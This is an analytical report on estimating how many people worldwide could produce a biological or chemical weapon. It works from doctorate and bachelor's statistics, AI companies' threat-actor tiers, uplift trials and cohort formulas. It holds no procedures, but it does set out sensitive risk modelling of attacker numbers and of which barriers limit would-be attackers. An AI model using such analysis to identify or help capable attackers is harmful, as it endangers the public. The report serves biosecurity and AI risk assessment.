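# Estimating how many people could carry out a biological or chemical attack from degree, workforce and membership statistics

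## Why attacker numbers are estimated from degrees and jobs

Assessments of biological and chemical terrorism usually include an estimate of how many people alive today could make such a weapon if they tried. AI companies now need this estimate too. Several of them test whether their models help untrained people with laboratory biology, but they can tell little about the level of danger from a test result without knowing how many people it applies to. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes if an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to produce an influenza virus. Company safety policies describe possible attackers only by threat actor tier (a class defined by skill and resources, such as novices or expert teams), and nobody keeps a list of who belongs to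 each tier.

Counting attackers directly doesn't work, so analysts start with groups that are already counted, such as people with biology doctorates, employed chemists or members of a microbiology society. They then lower that number to exclude people who could not do the work, and raise it to include people who could but are missing from the statistics.

### Too few attackers to count

Individuals and groups outside governments have rarely used biological weapons, and have killed few people with them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) took its figures from a 2015 review of risky virus research, which listed 24 biocrimes from 1990 to 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, or about one of each a year. Many of these were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The biocrimes caused one recorded death, and the only terrorist incident that killed anyone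 was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people.

Other compilers give different totals. *From pandemics to preparedness* (2025) gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019. *Going Viral*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, uses a University of Maryland database that held 107 incidents in 2017. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, a study of attackers outside governments, lists 123 biological events for 1990 to 2020 alone. The largest total is nearly four times the smallest, probably because the compilers disagree about what counts as an incident. Chemical events are more common, with 434 in the same thirty years, but in more than a third of them the agent is recorded only as "unknown poison" or "unknown chemical", which makes it hard to infer the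 attacker's training.

Even a longer list of incidents would not show why attacks are rare. Hardly anyone may be able to carry one out, or many people may be able to but hardly any want to. The biosecurity practitioners whom Olvera (2026) interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gave both reasons: biological weapons are hard to make, and they are also bad weapons, which nobody can aim or time, so people who want to do harm choose bombs and guns. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity mostly to technological limits and assumes that plenty of people would have the motive. The incident lists fit either explanation, so they can't show whether the pool of capable people is small or large.

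A period without attacks reveals little about how many people could carry one out, as Righetti's figures illustrate. Righetti puts the number of people who could engineer a virus and avoid being stopped at about 89,000 worldwide, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15%, and the share of attacks that grow into an epidemic at one in five. The yearly chance of an attack, whether or not it spreads, is then roughly 0.75%. At that rate, the probability of seeing no attack in twenty years is about 86%. With a tenth as many capable people and all else equal, it is 98.5%. Twenty years without an attack is likely in both cases, so it would barely help distinguish 89,000 capable people from 8,900. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking a forecast of very rare events against the past yields little information.

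### The terms and the formula

Nobody can count the people with weapons-relevant skill, so analysts use a *proxy*, something they can count, such as degrees awarded. The *headcount* is the number of people who hold a given credential, and the *skill share* is the fraction of them who could do the laboratory work in question. Education statistics mostly give a *flow*, the number of people who gain a credential each year, but a risk assessment needs the *stock*, the number of working-age people who hold it. The same estimate can easily *overcount*, by including people who lack the skill, and *undercount*, by leaving out people who have it.

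*Bench skill* is the ability to carry out laboratory procedures successfully by hand, as distinct from knowing about them. Much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by practice or from colleagues and which written instructions do not fully convey. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, compares laboratory work to a trade historically learned almost by apprenticeship, and says in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that owning the recipe does not mean one can bake the soufflé. If Endy is right, the number of people who have spent years in a laboratory would be a better proxy for the number with bench skill than the number who have read the relevant papers. Published estimates generally take *reverse genetics*, the standard research technique of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, as the reference skill. Few people outside a small group of specialists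 perform it regularly, and experts disagree about how hard it would be for anyone else to learn.

With these terms the whole calculation fits on one line:

**capable people = headcount × skill share + capable people outside the headcount**

Suppose an invented country awards 50 microbiology degrees a year and has 1,000 working-age people who hold one. If one holder in ten could do the work, and 20 people without the degree could too, perhaps technicians who learned on the job, the number of capable people is 1,000 × 0.10 + 20 = 120. Counting all degree holders would give 1,000, which includes 900 people who lack the skill and omits 20 who have it. Counting only one year's degrees would give 50. The share of holders with the skill is the main concern because no register records it. If it were 2%, the estimate would be 40, and if it were 30%, the estimate would be 320.

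Real estimates split the population into several groups and add up the results. Righetti uses three, with these central values for the whole world:

| Group | Headcount | Skill share | Capable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 30,000 |
| Science and engineering bachelors | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 |
| Everyone else considered | 200 million | 0.1% | 200,000 |

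Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, and the column totals 430,000. (The published 89,000 is lower because it also excludes people whom practical obstacles or the police would stop, and because it comes from a simulation over wide ranges.) The PhDs are by far the most skilled group but contribute only 7% of the total. Nearly all of the total comes from very large headcounts multiplied by very small fractions, and those fractions are the least certain numbers in the table. Righetti rates the evidence on laboratory success as low and notes that experts disagree about it. If the share in the bottom row were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would fall by 180,000, and there are no existing data to establish which value is right.

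### Skill, access and intent

The Combating Terrorism Center, following a common convention, treats a threat as a combination of intent and capability. Counting potential attackers requires dividing capability further into skill and access to a laboratory and materials. A retired virologist may have the skill but no laboratory, and a wealthy amateur may be able to pay for a laboratory without knowing how to work in it. Intent is separate from both, and almost nobody in either position wants to do harm.

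Degree and job statistics are informative about skill, but much less so about access and hardly at all about intent, so they can reasonably be used to estimate only the number of people with the skill. Published figures often factor in access too. Righetti's headcounts, for example, include only people who could afford the equipment, which the study takes to be 60% of people with PhDs or bachelor's degrees and 30% of everyone else. Removing that filter raises the PhD headcount from 150,000 to 250,000 and the bachelor's headcount from 20 million to about 33 million. The filter makes sense in a model of lone attackers who must pay their own way, but in a count of skilled people it leaves out 40% of those with PhDs or bachelor's degrees and 70% of the largest group.

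The same thing happens in the two American estimates that Olvera reports. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND keeps only the 20–30% of researchers who have certain equipment at hand, which alone shrinks the estimate three- to fivefold. The filters used by Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, include equipment and long unsupervised hours in the laboratory, and his final figure is 40 to 70 people. Such filters also tend to overlap, because someone who is good at a procedure has probably learned it in a laboratory equipped for it. If one researcher in ten has the skill, one in ten has the equipment, and they are largely the same people, then close to one in ten has both. Multiplying the two fractions would give one in a hundred, which is far too low.

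Intent reduces the estimate far more than access does. Righetti assumes that in a given year, about 0.3 in every million people with laboratory biology PhDs and about 0.03 in every million with science bachelor's degrees would try to make a virus as a weapon. These rates are guesses, and the study grades the evidence for them as low. But at any plausible rate, nearly all the people counted in a figure such as 89,000 are ordinary scientists and graduates who will never be a danger to anyone.

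### Whether a large number matters

If almost none of these people will ever attack, the size of the group may not matter. The standard treatment of this question is Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), which starts from the observation that biotechnology is giving more powerful tools to a growing number of actors. It compares the risk from the many weak actors with the risk from the few strong ones. The paper models an attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises the chain as running from a malicious intention through an idea and a design to a live agent and its release. The model assumes a great many weak actors and very few strong ones, and an actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

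In a simplified example with invented numbers, 10,000 weak actors and 10 strong actors all attempt an attack. Each weak actor passes any given step with probability 0.1, and each strong actor with probability 0.9. The expected number of successes in each group is the group's size times its probability raised to the number of steps.

| Steps in the chain | Successes, 10,000 weak actors | Successes, 10 strong actors |
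|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

When an attack requires many steps, the perpetrator is likely to be a strong actor, even though weak actors are a thousand times more numerous. With few enough steps, a weak actor becomes the more likely perpetrator, and the number of weak actors then matters a great deal. Sandberg and Nelson reach both results in the full model. They add that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main constraint.

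Montague's *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) builds on that last point. The paper credits Sandberg and Nelson with the view that weak actors, taken as a class, account for most of the danger. This misreads their abstract, in which the expected perpetrator is a highly powered actor and weak actors take over only if the chain gets shorter. Montague's own argument does not depend on the misreading. He says that an agent capable of a global catastrophe must spread by itself, be new to the defenders, and come out of the same repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning as any other technology. How a new organism spreads depends overwhelmingly on the environment it enters, so a developer cannot calculate it from the design and has to find out through slow, costly trials, repeated after every change. Montague puts this step at tens of thousands to tens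 of millions of times harder than the ones before it, so only a deliberate and well-funded organisation could manage it.

In the three-step row of the table, making one step ten thousand times less likely for the weak actors drops their expected successes from 10 to 0.001. Doubling their number then raises this only to 0.002, so large counts could mislead policy. Montague concludes that controls on access to biological tools burden many legitimate researchers to stop people who were never a serious threat, and that governments would do better to have intelligence agencies look for the few large programmes that could succeed. The Forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* instead places most of the risk with numerous, poorly resourced actors and would give priority to keeping future weapons out of their reach.

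Montague's conclusion covers only new, self-spreading agents with catastrophic effects, and he grants that known agents are still dangerous and that agriculture may be an exception. It does not cover chemical weapons, or an attack like the anthrax letters, which killed five people with an agent that does not spread from person to person. For harm on that scale, the number of capable people still matters. The multiplier also rests on argument rather than measurement, and the experts Righetti interviewed mostly held a different view. Many said that no single technical step currently blocks every attempt, and described several imperfect barriers in sequence.

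If those experts are right, the risk depends more or less directly on the number of capable people. In Righetti's scenario of an AI system that coaches people through both laboratory work and planning, that number rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The chance rises sevenfold while the number of people rises elevenfold, because most of the added people come from the less trained groups, whose members Righetti assumes are less likely to try. A single total would hide this difference between groups, so an estimate is more useful when it reports each group separately.

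## Turning a threat actor tier into a group that can be counted

Before analysts can report each group separately, they have to decide who belongs to it. AI companies' safety policies are a natural starting point because they describe the people whose abilities the companies worry about increasing. But the policies use terms like "novice" and "low skill", while statistical offices count degrees, jobs and enrolments. Analysts have to match these terms to statistical categories, and two reasonable ways of doing so can put the same person in different groups.

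### How companies describe the attacker

For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers as of 21 April 2026. Three of the twelve (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) do not describe a chemical or biological attacker. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and the Emirati developer G42 to an "individual with only introductory biology experience". The start-up Magic describes a cyberattacker fairly fully, as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, but for biology its policy mentions only a non-expert or an expert.

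Anthropic's wording comes closest to a published statistic. In version 3.1 of its policy, which Zhang quotes, the lower tier is "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". Many countries count degrees in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). But the degree is only an example of a basic technical background, so a laboratory technician without such a degree may belong to the tier too. In an earlier version, Anthropic justified this threshold by warning that helping people in this tier "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this kind of damage, but it gave no number.

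Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4. In May, version 3.3 (Anthropic, 2026) revised the higher tier, which covers novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks company documents, the old wording referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists. This makes the tier harder to count, because it now describes the expertise the model replaces rather than the people it helps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, does not list the lower tier among recent changes to the policy, so that tier has probably kept its degree example.

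OpenAI describes a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" in both its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The word "relevant" presumably narrows the group to people who know some biology or chemistry, but OpenAI doesn't specify a level of education. OpenAI's post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* refers instead to "people with minimal expertise", which could include people with no technical background.

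Microsoft's February 2025 policy describes an expert as having "PhD level education in related fields" and a medium-skilled actor as having, for example, "STEM education". Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and Meta's April 2026 policy refers to "low and moderate skill actors" and "high-skilled actors". Neither of these two policies mentions a credential. As Zhang points out, a reader cannot tell from such labels where low skill ends and medium skill begins.

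The pairings below are judgement calls, but any other choice of statistic would also put some people on the wrong side of the line.

| Tier wording | Nearest statistical category | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: basic technical background, e.g. undergraduate STEM degree | People with STEM bachelor's degrees | Programmers and mathematicians with no laboratory experience | Technicians without a degree, biology students |
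| OpenAI: basic relevant technical background | People with bachelor's degrees in biology or chemistry | Graduates who left the field decades ago | Technicians, and graduates of other subjects who took relevant courses |
| Microsoft: medium-skilled, e.g. STEM education | People with STEM bachelor's degrees | Engineers who have never handled a biological sample | People with vocational science training |
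| Microsoft: PhD-level education in related fields | People with doctorates in biology or chemistry | Ecologists and computational biologists | Experienced researchers without a doctorate |
| Amazon: non-subject matter expert | Undergraduates enrolled in biology | New students who have not yet passed a course | People who took a biology course but graduated in another subject |
| Google DeepMind: low to medium resourced | None; household wealth is the closest | Most of the population | Unclear, as "resourced" has no definition |
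| Meta: low and moderate skill | None | Unclear | Unclear |

Zhang addresses this by describing an attacker with six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Degrees mainly indicate prior knowledge, and only roughly. One example is a lone researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and a few months to spend. Zhang puts this person on the third of five knowledge levels, for people who can plan an approach. The fourth is for people who can carry out the work and fix problems without help. Two people with the same degree could be on different levels, and a count of degrees would not separate them.

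Wealth surveys give some indication of who has money, and job statistics give some indication of who works near laboratory equipment. Organisation and time have no obvious proxy. A headcount can therefore cover only part of one of Zhang's profiles, and the analyst must handle the rest with filters or assumptions.

### Degree, coursework or experience

Righetti sorts people into the study's three groups by degree. The study mentions wealth and "agenticness", roughly the capacity to act on one's own initiative, as other possible criteria, but it uses education because the literature on weapons expertise discusses it at length and because data exist. The availability of data matters more for counting, since no register records how agentic people are.

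Dividing people by degree has drawbacks. The middle group, people with STEM bachelor's degrees, includes both microbiologists and software engineers. The last group, everyone else, has no credential to count, so Righetti assumes its yearly intake is about double the number of all new bachelor's graduates. The categories also hold only for fairly short efforts. Righetti's analysis of how long attackers would persevere stops at two years, because someone with a bachelor's degree who spent longer learning laboratory biology could have obtained a PhD instead.

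Coursework can define a tier more precisely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a study by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, tested whether an AI model helped non-experts write better attack plans. It set a minimum and maximum background for participants in each weapon group, except the nuclear group, which had no minimum. For biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, cell biology or genetics. Advanced courses taken at school could count, but anatomy, nutrition and ecology did not. Participants could be partway through a major or minor in the life sciences, but those who had completed one or had equivalent experience were excluded. The chemistry rules follow the same pattern.

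Gupta and colleagues argue that people below the floor could not act on a model's instructions. They also argue that people above the ceiling already know enough to plan or carry out an attack unaided, so their results would mix existing skill with help from the model. The argument for the ceiling is plausible for planning, which the study tested, but much less so for laboratory work. Righetti estimates that about 1% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree could produce a virus. Even if all of that 1% had studied biology, and biology graduates made up only a tenth of the STEM total, nine in ten biology graduates would lack the skill. On those figures, the ceiling excludes many people whom a model might newly enable.

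The coursework rule is also hard to turn into a headcount because degree statistics record the subject people graduated in, not the individual courses they took. The study could check coursework because its staff vetted more than 2,000 registrants by hand. They recruited through professors, university mailing lists and social media, which probably brought in mostly current students. In the general population, the same rule would also count people such as a 50-year-old accountant who passed a genetics course in 1996.

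Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists for the book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), distinguishes experts by their practical experience. A novice has a general education in the discipline but no specific or practical expertise. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge and a speciality such as virology, but no practical experience of developing weapons. An expert has both the theoretical knowledge and practical experience directly applicable to weapons development. By this standard, most scientists in the Iraqi and South African state programmes were sub-experts. So are most virologists with PhDs, who would count as experts under Microsoft's wording.

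Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to capturing bench skill, but its group is the hardest to count. Job titles are a rough guide to who does laboratory work, but they do not show whether someone's experience would carry over to a weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley warns that expertise with one microorganism does not necessarily transfer to another, and that an expert who switches may have to learn much as a novice would. The number of experts therefore depends on the agent, unlike the number of PhDs.

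### A programmer and a biology student

Two examples are a computer science graduate who has never studied college-level biology and a second-year biology student who has passed a cell biology course.

| Definition | Computer science graduate | Second-year biology student |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lower tier | In | Unclear, no degree yet |
| OpenAI's novice | Probably out | In |
| Microsoft's medium-skilled actor | In | Unclear |
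| Righetti's groups | STEM bachelor | Everyone else |
| Gupta and colleagues' biology group | Out, below the floor | In |
| Ouagrham-Gormley's categories | Below novice | Novice |

Google DeepMind's and Meta's wordings don't determine which tier either person belongs to. Righetti's central estimates treat people with a STEM bachelor's degree as ten times as likely as everyone else to be able to produce a virus, so they rate the programmer as ten times as likely as the biology student. That is surely the wrong way round for these two people. The total could still be right, because the 1% is an average over a very mixed group and can be accurate for the group while being far off for many of its members.

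Small changes in education would change which groups both people belong to. One qualifying course would put the programmer in Gupta and colleagues' biology group. The programmer's finished degree wouldn't prevent this, because the study's upper limit on qualifications applies only to the life sciences. When the biology student graduates in two years, they will be too qualified for that study and will join Righetti's group of people with STEM bachelor's degrees.

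### When the people tested are not the people counted

An uplift trial compares people working with and without an AI system on the same tasks, so it can show how much the system raises the skill share. Multiplying that rise by a headcount gives the number of newly capable people, but only if the trial and the headcount cover the same group.

Suppose a trial on biology students finds that an AI system raises the share who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. Applying that rise to Righetti's 20 million STEM bachelor's graduates gives 2 million more capable people. Now suppose only 5 million of them studied a life science, and the rise among the other 15 million is 1 point because they have so little relevant training. The increase is 500,000 plus 150,000, or 650,000, about a third of the first estimate. (The trial result, the split and the 1-point rise are invented.) Conversely,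 if a trial on programmers found almost no effect, applying its result to biologists could underestimate the increase.

Righetti avoids part of this problem by setting the trial's threshold for a group that the model also counts. The threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of STEM bachelor's graduates who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. But the scenario also raises the share of everyone else with the skill from 0.1% to 1%, and a trial on STEM graduates could not confirm that figure. Before any allowance for practical obstacles or the police, this second increase adds 1.8 million people out of 200 million, compared with 2 million added among the graduates. Almost half of the projected increase would therefore come from people the trial did not test.

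Findings of no effect are just as easy to overgeneralize. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, but their participants all fell between the floor and the ceiling, so the finding is weak evidence about people with biology degrees, who might gain more. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people absorb new technical knowledge more easily when they already have related knowledge, and on that view a biology graduate could make better use of a model's advice than someone who has passed one course.

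Comparing trials is difficult for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues list earlier studies whose participants include 50 experts and 50 students in an OpenAI trial, 30 experts in an Anthropic trial and 153 novices in a 2026 laboratory trial. The baseline also varies, which Zhang describes as measuring each change from a different zero. OpenAI's novice tier measures help against the tools available in 2021, while Gupta and colleagues' control group had internet access through an ordinary search engine.

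Zhang proposes that developers publish a full attacker profile before each test, and that an outside body check that the test matched it. Zhang argues that companies that worry about different attackers could still share this scheme, because it requires only a common vocabulary, and that it would make their disagreements public. To support a headcount, the published profile would also have to include something countable. If a trial recorded each participant's degree subject, highest qualification and relevant courses, analysts could work out the effect for each kind of graduate and weight the results to match the population they are counting.

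## From degrees awarded each year to people alive today

After choosing a degree as the proxy for a tier, an analyst has to convert the number of graduates each year into the number of degree holders alive today. Righetti's appendix works through this conversion in more detail than the other estimates discussed so far. Righetti starts with American graduates because the data on them are the best, estimates how many past classes are still of working age, and scales the result up to the world.

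### Which degrees to count

The best source on American doctorates is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a yearly census by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. According to NCSES's method description, *Data source*, the survey covers only research doctorates, which require a dissertation or an equivalent project. The 2024 round covered 58,131 people who earned research doctorates from 459 institutions between July 2023 and June 2024. About 91.5% of them answered, and NCSES took the field of study of the rest from university records, so the counts by field should be close to complete.

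These are the most relevant counts from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*:

| Year | All biological and biomedical sciences | Biochemistry, biophysics and molecular biology | Microbiology and immunology | Virology (part of microbiology and immunology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,243 | 1,346 | 972 | 107 |
| 2022 | 9,373 | 1,554 | 1,088 | 123 |
| 2023 | 9,715 | 1,508 | 1,092 | 111 |
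| 2024 | 9,797 | 1,515 | 1,092 | 91 |

For other degrees, analysts use tables from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a different agency with a similar acronym. Its doctoral figures are easy to misuse because they also count professional degrees, such as those of physicians and lawyers, as doctorates. NCES's *Bachelor's, master's, and doctor's degrees conferred by postsecondary institutions* gives 194,059 doctor's degrees for 2020–21, nearly four times the 52,159 research doctorates in the survey for the same year. Professional degrees account for most of the difference.

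Workforce figures on websites that repackage government data also need care. Data USA's *Microbiological Sciences & Immunology* reports 4,834 American degrees in these subjects in 2022, at all levels but most often bachelor's, and a workforce of 2.99 million. But 45 years of classes that size would produce only about 218,000 people, so the workforce figure must describe a much wider group, perhaps everyone with a biology degree. Data USA's *General Microbiology* covers a narrower subject, with 2,646 degrees in 2024, yet shows an even larger workforce of 3.23 million.

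The OECD and UNESCO publish graduate numbers for many countries, but their field categories are too broad to count microbiology or virology graduates separately. Righetti uses their data only for general figures, such as the size of the American working-age population and the number of researchers per million people.

The choice of fields makes a large difference even within the American doctorate data. Righetti tries to count doctorates that probably taught relevant laboratory skills, and gets about 2,600 a year from the 2022 survey and 3,600 from the 2019 survey. The 2022 figure adds up two groups in the table above (microbiology and immunology; biochemistry, biophysics and molecular biology). The 2019 figure adds up fourteen narrower fields, including genetics, cell biology, toxicology and epidemiology. Righetti settles on 3,000 in the appendix, though the main table uses 2,600.

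The apparent fall of a thousand graduates in three years comes from a change in which fields were counted. NCSES changed its field list in 2021, replacing 334 codes with more than 1,650, and Righetti chose different fields from each list. The gap is even larger when both selections are applied to the same year. In 2024, the two broad groups contained 2,607 doctorates, while the nearest matches to the fourteen older fields added up to about 4,150.

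The broad groups wrongly leave out 627 people with doctorates in cell and molecular biology, most of whom have probably spent years doing laboratory work. The fourteen fields wrongly include 376 epidemiologists, who work mainly with data. Adding cell and molecular biology and genetics to the two broad groups, and leaving out epidemiology, would give a total of about 3,700 people.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, started from a much smaller group. In testimony to the US Senate in 2022, which Righetti cites, Esvelt counted 125 American doctorates in virology a year and at least four times as many in related fields with similar skills. Righetti's yearly figure is five to seven times Esvelt's 500. Righetti explains that Esvelt counted people who already have the necessary skills, while the larger figure also includes people who might acquire them with practice, so it needs a lower skill share.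 Esvelt's 125 nearly matches the virology count for 2022 but is well above the 2024 count of 91. That fall may not reflect a real drop in training, because someone who studies viruses for five years can graduate with a degree in microbiology, and the count could change by a quarter if a few departments renamed their programmes.

Field labels can also distort comparisons over time. NCSES publishes separate trend tables that convert the new codes back to the old fields, and warns that they do not match the single-year tables. The trend table lists 220 doctorates in cellular and developmental biology and anatomy for 2024, down from 607 in 2014. The single-year table lists 792 in almost the same category, probably because the trend table puts cell and molecular biology elsewhere. An analyst who compared an old figure from one set with a new figure from the other could report a large rise or fall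 that never happened.

Using an NCES table, Righetti counts about 438,000 STEM degrees among the 2.1 million bachelor's degrees awarded each year. The STEM figure presumably includes the natural sciences, mathematics, computing and engineering, for which NCES has separate columns, and excludes the health professions. According to more recent NCES data, the total for all subjects fell from 2.07 million in 2020–21 to 1.97 million in 2022–23.

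### A forecast of future microbiologists

RAND tried to find out how fast the specialist group is growing. In August 2025 its crowd-forecasting programme, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, published four questions meant to help estimate how many people worldwide, outside governments, are capable of causing a pandemic. Three were about start-up funding for biotechnology companies. The fourth, *How many people will earn research doctorates in microbiology and immunology fields* (2025), was about the American total over the academic years 2026 to 2030.

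RAND's explanation of the series refers to virology graduates, but the question covers a group twelve times as large. Of the 1,092 doctorates in 2024, 91 were in virology and 357 were in immunology. RAND also described the number of virology graduates as rising since 2021, which was true of the data through 2023, but the 2024 figure is below the 2021 figure.

The crowd's forecast in early December 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, was as follows:

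| Doctorates, 2026–2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4,499 or fewer | 6% |
| 4,500–4,999 | 12% |
| 5,000–5,499 | 75% |
| 5,500–5,999 | 7% |
| 6,000 or more | 1% |

Five more years like 2024 would produce 5,460 doctorates, close to the top of the favoured range, so the forecasters expected roughly level numbers, with a fall more likely than a rise. But the crowd may have added very little. The user dante (2025), who wrote the question, had listed initial probabilities of 5%, 12%, 76%, 6% and 1%, and none of them moved by more than a percentage point in nearly four months of forecasting. Nobody will score the result, because RAND designated the question as unscored and the RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving an archive of scored questions only.

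Newer data suggest that graduating classes will shrink, though mostly after 2030. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in 2025. Total doctoral enrolment still rose by 0.9%, because students who started earlier are still enrolled. Since a biology doctorate usually takes five years or more, few of the 2025 entrants will graduate in time to affect RAND's total.

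Even a good forecast of class sizes would change the estimated stock very little. If the stock is equivalent to 29 full classes, as in the calculation below, one class that is 10% smaller than expected reduces it by about 0.3%. The number of past graduates who are still alive and still skilled matters far more.

### Effective cohorts

Suppose a university awards 100 degrees this year, awarded 90 last year and 81 the year before. The three classes contain 271 people, which is 2.71 times the size of this year's class. This ratio is the number of *effective cohorts*. Multiplying it by the size of the latest class gives the stock, so an analyst who has the ratio doesn't need to look up each past year.

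The same approach works for more classes, and for loss of skill as well as smaller numbers. Let *g* be the fraction by which classes shrink with each year further back, *d* the fraction of skill that graduates lose each year, and *N* the number of classes still of working age. Each class then counts for *q* times as much as the class after it:

**q = (1 − g) × (1 − d)**

**effective cohorts = 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) = (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)**

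Righetti takes working age as 20 to 64, which gives 45 cohorts. If every cohort had been as large as the latest one and all graduates had kept their skills, there would be 45 times as many skilled graduates of working age as degrees awarded each year. But in the late 1970s, American universities awarded only 35–40% as many STEM bachelor's degrees and biology doctorates as they do now. Righetti converts this into a decline of 2.2–2.5% for each year back. With *g* at 2.2% and no skill loss, *q* is 0.978, and 0.978 to the power of 45 is 0.367. The formula gives (1 − 0.367) / 0.022, or about 29 effective cohorts of doctorates.

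The allowance for lost skill is much less certain. Laboratory techniques have changed since the 1980s, and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed DNA, is only about twenty years old, but older scientists have more experience and may relearn quickly. The experts Righetti consulted did not know how to put a number on this, so the study uses wide ranges, from 0.5% to 5% a year for doctorates and from 0.1% to 2% for bachelor's degrees.

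| Effective cohorts | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM bachelors |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 45 | 45 |
| Smaller past classes only | 29 | 28 |
| Skill loss only | 22 | 40 |
| Both | 16 | 25 |

The formula reproduces the whole doctorate column with a skill loss of 3.7% a year, and the bachelor's column with about 0.55%. The doctorate figure is well above the midpoint of Righetti's stated range, 2.75%, which would give 18 effective cohorts instead of 16. The low end of the range would give 26 cohorts and the high end 14. The published interval of 8.4 to 24 cohorts extends below 14, and its lower end would require a loss of about 10% a year. Esvelt assumed 20 cohorts, so the two estimates roughly agree, but both depend on judgement about how quickly people lose laboratory skill.

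The evidence on past class sizes is better, and it suggests that 16 is somewhat low. The NCSES trend table shows 1,133 microbiology and immunology doctorates in 2014 and 1,092 in 2024. If classes had grown by 2.2% a year, the 2014 class would have had only about 870. Biology as a whole grew by 9.4% over the decade, but much of the growth was in general biology and in computational fields such as bioinformatics. If the relevant laboratory fields grew by 2.2% a year until 2014 and then stayed level, the 29 effective cohorts become about 35, and the 16 becomes about 19.

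Growth was uneven before 2014 too. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*, the total for all science and engineering fields stayed between 27,000 and 28,000 from 1994 to 2004, then rose to 35,369 by 2009. A constant growth rate misses such changes, so it would be more accurate to add up the actual yearly figures, which are available for American doctorates.

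The 45 classes are also too many for doctorates, because almost no one finishes a doctorate at 20. If people graduate at 29 and work through age 64, the workforce contains 36 classes. Using 36 lowers the 29 effective cohorts to 25, but lowers the skill-adjusted 16 only to 15, because the skill adjustment has already reduced the oldest classes to almost nothing.

A bigger concern is that the 16 already includes an adjustment for forgotten skill. Multiplying it by 2,600 doctorates a year gives about 42,000, which is the number of fresh graduates whose combined skill would equal that of everyone with a relevant doctorate. Without the adjustment, the same flow gives about 75,000 people, and only this figure is a headcount in the formula *headcount × skill share*. An analyst who starts from the 42,000 must use the skill share of recent graduates, because using the average for all living graduates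 would subtract the forgotten skill twice. Righetti gives a 20% skill share without stating which of these two groups it describes.

The estimate also depends on who is still counted after graduating. The National Academies' *Addressing the Nation's Changing Needs for Biomedical and Behavioral Scientists* (2000) counted people with biomedical doctorates as part of the "potential workforce" even if they worked in another scientific field or had left the labour force, because they might come back. It makes sense to include them in a count of potential attackers too, since people don't lose what they learned in a laboratory job when they leave it. The National Academies had to leave out people who moved into biomedicine from other fields, because the data did not identify them. A count based on biology degrees also misses them.

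### Checking the bachelor's count against the census

The US Census Bureau asks people directly about their degrees, so its figures can be used to check the cohort method. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau* (2026) reports that 41.6 million Americans aged 25 and over held at least a bachelor's degree in STEM "or a related field" in 2025. The cohort method gives 438,000 × 28, or about 12.3 million. Even 45 full-sized classes would total only 19.7 million.

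Most of the gap seems to come from different definitions. The Census Bureau's category covers about 47% of all Americans with degrees, and its related fields probably include nursing and other health subjects. Righetti's STEM total is 21% of the bachelor's degrees awarded in a year. The Census figures imply about 88.5 million graduates of all kinds, and 21% of that is 18.6 million.

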